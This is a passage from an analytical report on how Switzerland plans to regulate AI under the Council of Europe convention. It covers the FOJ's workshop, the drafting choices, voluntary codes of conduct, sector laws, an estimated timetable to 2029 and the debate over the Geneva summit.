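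Whether the private company has such duties at all depends on the bill. It might have to explain a ranking that a human then used, check the system for discrimination before deployment, or answer to a supervisory authority for AI. Its existing duties under the Data Protection Act apply either way.

### The workshop of October 2025

On 27 October 2025 the FOJ discussed the main questions with about 60 people from politics, public administration, business, research and civil society. Participants included people from economiesuisse, AlgorithmWatch, Google, Microsoft, UBS and the trade union syndicom. Expédition Futur, a politically neutral non-profit from Bern, ran the event and wrote the report on it. The organisation cautions that the views in the report are not representative and do not reflect the position of the FOJ or the Federal Council.

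The 39 pages of preparatory papers covered nine themes and asked participants which additions to Swiss law they thought necessary:

| Theme | Questions and options |
|---|---|
| Impact assessment | How to make it precise but practical, and how to combine it with the data protection assessment |
| Bans | Which uses to prohibit, if any, with what exceptions, and whether for the state, companies or both |
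| Democracy | Whether new forms of disinformation and political profiling call for another look at the law |
| Equality | Whether to add transparency duties and discrimination checks |
| Automated decisions | Whether to extend information rights to partly automated decisions |
| Technical standards and codes | Whether the law should refer to them, and for which subjects |
| Supervision | Whether to create a new authority or extend an existing one's mandate |
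| Transparency | Whether further duties are necessary, given the lack of general AI notices, labels and a compulsory register |
| Innovation and research | Whether the rules on pilot projects and sandboxes are sufficient |

Participants broadly agreed that transparency, traceability and responsibility should apply in both the public and private sectors. Several groups thought people should always know whether they are dealing with a person or an AI system, and regarded this as a minimum for companies too. Most participants preferred measured regulation that builds on existing law.

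Bans divided the groups more. Several were very reluctant to introduce new ones, while members of the democracy group supported some specific prohibitions in law. According to the FOJ's workshop papers, a ban on state uses of AI would be largely symbolic, because the Constitution already forbids the state to restrict fundamental rights without a legal basis or to violate their core, and Parliament could later repeal a statutory ban. Parliament could instead require its own prior approval, in a federal act, for certain uses. The constitutional rule does not apply to private companies, so banning a practice in the private sector would require explicit legislation.

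An act can make a particular technical standard binding by referring to it, or it can refer to the "state of the art", which obliges companies to keep up as standards change. The second method needs fewer amendments, but it would give Parliament less control over what companies must do and hand more lawmaking to the private bodies that write the standards.

Participants also disagreed about who in the supply chain should have duties. Because the Federal Council rejected product regulation, the FOJ expects the rules to apply mainly to deployers, the organisations that use a system or make it available on their own responsibility. It asked whether developers and sellers should have duties too.

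Several groups said developers should bear responsibility, because the biggest risks arise when they design and train a system. Small firms also often lack the resources for a thorough risk analysis. Others wanted deployers to remain mainly responsible, since they decide what a system is for and where to use it. In the hiring example, the employer decides how much weight to give the ranking but may be unable to explain it without the seller's help. Requiring sellers to supply the information needed to explain a ranking would help employers without making sellers answer for every hiring decision.

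### What the drafters have to decide

The Federal Council named four subjects for the bill: transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision. The FOJ also lists impact assessment among its priorities, which makes sense given the gap under Article 16. Sustainability and digital sovereignty are outside the FOJ's mandate because the convention does not deal with them.

The form of the legislation was still undecided in late 2025. Although the Federal Council had asked for sector-specific changes as far as possible, the FOJ wrote that the government would decide later between a special AI act and amendments to existing laws. It considered the content more important than the form. Several groups at the workshop opposed a special act and suggested extending the laws on data protection, product safety and product liability. In *KI in der Schweiz* (2026), the business federation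 economiesuisse also opposes an AI-specific law.

Only amending existing laws could be awkward. A duty to assess systems that process no personal data does not fit easily into the Data Protection Act, and rules that every sector shares would have to be repeated in many sector laws. A short act with the common rules might be simpler, even if most of the detail stayed in sector laws.

Supervision involves a similar choice. A new federal authority could cover the whole convention, and some workshop participants proposed an independent "Swissmedic for AI", named after the agency that regulates medicines. Extending an existing authority's mandate would avoid creating a new institution, but the FOJ sees a risk of scattering responsibilities. The FDPIC already examines many of the relevant systems, though it would need a mandate and expertise well beyond data protection. If several authorities share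 the work, the law will have to coordinate them and limit contradictory decisions. Parliament would also have to settle their powers and how their role relates to the courts'.

The bill must also settle how closely companies' duties should match the state's. Some workshop participants wanted the same basic rules for both, for legal certainty and equal treatment, while others wanted more flexibility. Identical rules would probably go further than the FOJ's reading of the convention requires, but very different ones would be hard to apply where companies build or run systems for public authorities. A supplier could have strict duties under a government contract and lighter ones when it sells the same system to a private client.

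## Voluntary measures, sector rules and the delayed timetable

While the FOJ drafts the bill, OFCOM is coordinating non-binding measures, such as guidelines, industry standards, talks with individual sectors and voluntary commitments. It is working with the justice, foreign and economics ministries and aims to produce an implementation plan. On 28 October 2026 the Federal Council took note of the first two results, which OFCOM has published. They are a guide to help associations and companies write their own AI codes of conduct and a report on what federal offices are doing about AI in their sectors.

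The main argument for voluntary measures is speed. Laws usually take several years, while other measures can start soon, according to *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026), a Swiss government press release about a meeting on 10 February 2026. At the meeting, people from politics, business, research and civil society broadly welcomed the plan to combine laws with other measures. They also discussed ideas for self-regulation from the media and energy industries, which the government counts as contributions to implementing the convention.

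### A toolkit for writing codes

OFCOM's guide offers ready-made text at three levels of detail and suggests a process for drawing up a commitment. An association can therefore adopt a code without writing it all itself, which should help small industries that have no AI lawyers.

The choice of level matters because it affects whether anyone can show that a company has broken its commitment. In a hypothetical clause on chatbots (not the guide's wording), a short version might promise only that the company uses AI transparently, and nobody could show that the company had broken it. A longer version could say that every chatbot identifies itself at the start of a conversation. A detailed one could also name the person responsible, set a date for checking compliance and tell customers where to complain.

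Voluntary codes can count towards implementing the convention, but they aren't enough on their own in Switzerland, where the main rules need a federal act. They are probably most useful for adding detail to the law. For example, if the law required companies to tell people about AI, a banking code could specify when and how banks should do so.

A code that fills in detail still needs a way to find and correct breaches. It also has to cover the companies most likely to cause harm, which may be the least willing to sign.

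### The media code as a test

The Swiss media industry has already written an AI code, which it plans to implement by the end of 2026. The publishers' association VSM developed it with the public broadcaster SRG SSR and the news agency Keystone-SDA, according to Sperlich's *Swiss media industry adopts AI code*. Publishers in French-speaking Switzerland also support it.

The Swiss media's AI code of conduct is based on the convention. Swissinfo's *Swiss media adopts AI code of conduct* describes a two-tier complaints procedure, an independent ombudsman, an annual report and a label. These features give readers a way to complain and outsiders some evidence of whether the code works.

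The code that Sperlich calls binding has no force of law and binds only the companies that accept it. A website filled with AI-generated news can ignore it if it belongs to no association. An industry ombudsman is also unlikely to satisfy the convention's requirements for complaints to an authority and for independent oversight, so the state would still have to provide both.

The media may also be an unusually easy case for voluntary codes. VSM's president, Andrea Masüger, called trust "the media's most precious asset", and a publisher that misleads its readers about AI risks losing them. An employer that ranks job applicants with a biased system faces less of this pressure, because the people it rejects are usually not its customers and many will never learn that it used AI. Codes seem likely to work best where companies already have a commercial reason to behave well, which makes them a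 poor substitute for law in areas such as hiring.

### What is happening in the sectors

OFCOM's sector report draws on a survey of all federal agencies and covers current and planned measures in fields such as transport, energy, health and media. It follows OFCOM's 2024 survey. According to Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026), the government wants the new stocktaking to show where authorities use AI and where there are risks.

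Progress varies widely between sectors. Road traffic already has binding rules. The Ordinance on Automated Driving, in force since 1 March 2025, lets drivers hand over control to an approved system on motorways, although they must be ready to take it back. It also allows driverless vehicles on approved routes. These rules mainly concern road safety and responsibility at the wheel, and do little about the convention's central concerns, such as a person's ability to contest a decision.

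The law on communication platforms and search engines is still a bill. The Federal Council said in April 2023 that it wanted to regulate companies such as Google and Facebook. It opened a consultation on 29 October 2025, with a deadline of 16 February 2026, according to *Nouvelle loi sur les plateformes de communication et les moteurs de recherche* (2025), a letter from DETEC, OFCOM's parent ministry.

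The digital industry association Swico (2026) objected to fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. It also rejected the proposed network blocks, which it considered a disproportionate interference with fundamental rights. It agreed that Switzerland should not copy the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. But because many platforms already have to follow that act, Swico wanted OFCOM, as the supervisor, to recognise equivalent measures so that companies would not have to do the same work twice.

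Sector laws can carry heavy penalties. The proposed fines are far larger than the Data Protection Act's maximum of 250,000 francs. A platform with a turnover of 10 billion francs could be fined up to 600 million.

After the consultation, the Federal Council expanded the protection of young people and added AI platforms to the platform bill, as Netzwoche's *Bundesrat will mehr Jugendschutz in geplanter Plattformregulierung* (2023, since updated) reports. Some AI services may therefore face binding duties under the platform law before the AI bill reaches Parliament. The drafters of the two bills will have to make their transparency rules compatible.

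*Plattformregulierung* (2026), a comment in the business magazine Bilanz on 22 October, argued that the Federal Council had stopped halfway with the platform bill and should make it stricter as it entered its next round.

In June 2025 the Federal Council proposed a media copyright bill that would make large technology companies pay for journalistic content. Both chambers of parliament have since sent it back because they want it to take account of AI, according to Netzwoche's *Parlament will KI-Anbieter in die Pflicht nehmen* (2025, since updated). The Federal Council must now examine how AI affects search engines, platforms and payment for journalism. Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament considers adding AI apps to media copyright bill* (2026) reported the decision on 17 June 2026.

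Members of Parliament were understandably uneasy, because a law written for search results might miss chatbots. A chatbot that summarises a whole article may be less likely to send the reader to the newspaper than a search engine that shows only a headline and two lines.

This is a weakness of regulating sector by sector, because each law can become outdated separately and each correction has to go through Parliament separately. A general AI act based on the convention would not have solved this problem, though, because Switzerland would still have had to settle payment for journalism in copyright law.

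### From the end of 2026 to spring 2027

The government originally promised a bill by the end of 2026. The Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI* still gives that date for the start of the consultation, and the Federal Office of Justice named the same deadline for its preliminary draft. The new date is spring 2027, which OFCOM's page of 28 October and Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026) both give without explaining the delay.

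A delay of a few months is minor compared with the time the remaining steps will take. The table is an unofficial estimate that assumes no setbacks and no referendum.

| Step | Estimated date | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation opens | April 2027 | The government keeps to its new date |
| Consultation closes | July 2027 | It lasts the usual minimum of three months |
| Bill goes to Parliament | March 2028 | Revision takes eight months |
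| Both chambers approve it | December 2028 | The chambers vote in consecutive sessions, in September and December |
| Referendum period ends | April 2029 | 100 days pass after publication in early January |
| Switzerland ratifies | Spring 2029 | The government acts promptly |

The estimate of eight months for revision is based on the platform bill, whose consultation closed in February 2026 and which Bilanz described as entering its next round in October. The AI bill could move faster, but it involves more ministries and has more unresolved questions. Voters will elect a new Parliament in October 2027, so many of the people who will decide on the bill may not be in office yet.

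The earliest plausible date for ratification is therefore about spring 2029, and a popular vote would probably delay it to late 2029 or 2030. Until the new rules apply, people will depend on existing law and any voluntary codes their bank, employer or newspaper has accepted.

### AI inside the federal administration

The convention's strictest duties apply to public authorities. As part of a parallel audit by several European countries, the Swiss Federal Audit Office (EFK) examined how the federal government manages its own AI. It looked at the Federal Chancellery, the statistics office, the federal IT office and OFCOM.

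EFK's *Internationaler Parallelaudit zur Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2025) found that Switzerland had a solid foundation. The government had an AI strategy for the administration and was preparing to implement the convention, and the auditors expected the overall framework to take shape by the end of 2026. They considered the direction of regulation settled but still saw gaps, and they thought the strategy needed a more workable plan of action.

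Federal offices had started more than 100 AI projects, mostly on their own initiative. Examples include MeteoSwiss's SwissPollen, an energy dashboard and chatbots. The auditors mainly criticised the projects for having little connection with the central work on strategy and rules. They warned that poor coordination could lead to "shadow IT", meaning systems that staff build or use outside the approved infrastructure. Such systems are hard to bring back under control.

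The EFK also said the government lacked flagship projects that would show the public how it uses AI responsibly, including in sensitive areas. It found very few systems that make administrative decisions or help prepare them, and wanted more of them.

That recommendation makes sense for efficiency, but it would also produce more partly automated decisions, where the FOJ sees a gap in the law.

The government plans to automate more of its case reviews, consultations between offices and back-office work in the coming years, according to Netzwoche's *Wie KI die Bundesverwaltung effizienter machen soll* (2026), which describes a government report on the potential and difficulties of using AI. Any systems it introduces before 2029 will probably be in use before the new safeguards exist. Federal offices could reduce this problem by applying the convention's standards early, for example by documenting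 how a system contributed to each decision.

Coordination has improved somewhat since the audit, as the Federal Chancellery has had a federal contact point for AI since 1 February 2026. But according to Swiss IT Magazine, the administration dropped two planned measures from its AI strategy in September 2026 because it had only two million francs for the work. In March, the government had budgeted 57 million francs for outside data and AI services. The two sums cover different things, but the contrast suggests that the government finds it easier to fund the use of AI than the steering of it.

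### Severe risks and the Geneva summit

Neither the planned bill nor the sector laws are mainly about severe risks from the most capable AI models, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control over AI systems. The convention includes a duty to manage risks that could cover some of these dangers, but it sets no specific limits on powerful models. Swiss law also has limited reach over companies that train their models abroad.

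The question has become more pressing in Swiss politics because Geneva will host an international AI summit in June 2027. In July 2026, Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for OFCOM, said that international AI governance was a good thing if it was "minimal" (Swissinfo, *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister*, 2026). By October, members of the National Council from all parliamentary groups were calling for the summit to focus on global AI risks (Schurter, *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*, 2026).

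In the autumn session, the Social Democrat Linda de Ventura and 14 co-signatories submitted a more specific motion to the National Council, "International rules for severe AI risks". They wanted the Federal Council to use the summit to pursue an international process towards a binding treaty that would be as ambitious as possible and control serious risks from particularly powerful AI. The Federal Council rejected the motion in November, although it partly shared the concern, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026).

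The Federal Council's rejection is only a recommendation, because Parliament decides on motions. If both chambers adopt one, the Federal Council has to act on it. But only a few sessions remain before the summit, so even a successful motion might come too late to shape the agenda much.

Seven years after work on it began, the Council of Europe's convention is still not in force. Someone who shares Rösti's view could conclude that an ambitious treaty on powerful models would take too long and that a few basic rules would attract more countries. De Ventura's supporters could answer that a slow process is a reason to start early, and that the convention shows how much governments can weaken a text to reach agreement.

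The case for binding international rules depends largely on whether countries can manage a risk separately. Switzerland can decide for itself how a Swiss employer may use hiring software, and the effects of a bad decision will mostly stay in Switzerland. It can't manage the risks of a dangerous model developed abroad and used everywhere on its own. The case for binding international rules is much stronger for such models than for most of what the Swiss bill will cover, even if agreement in Geneva is unlikely.
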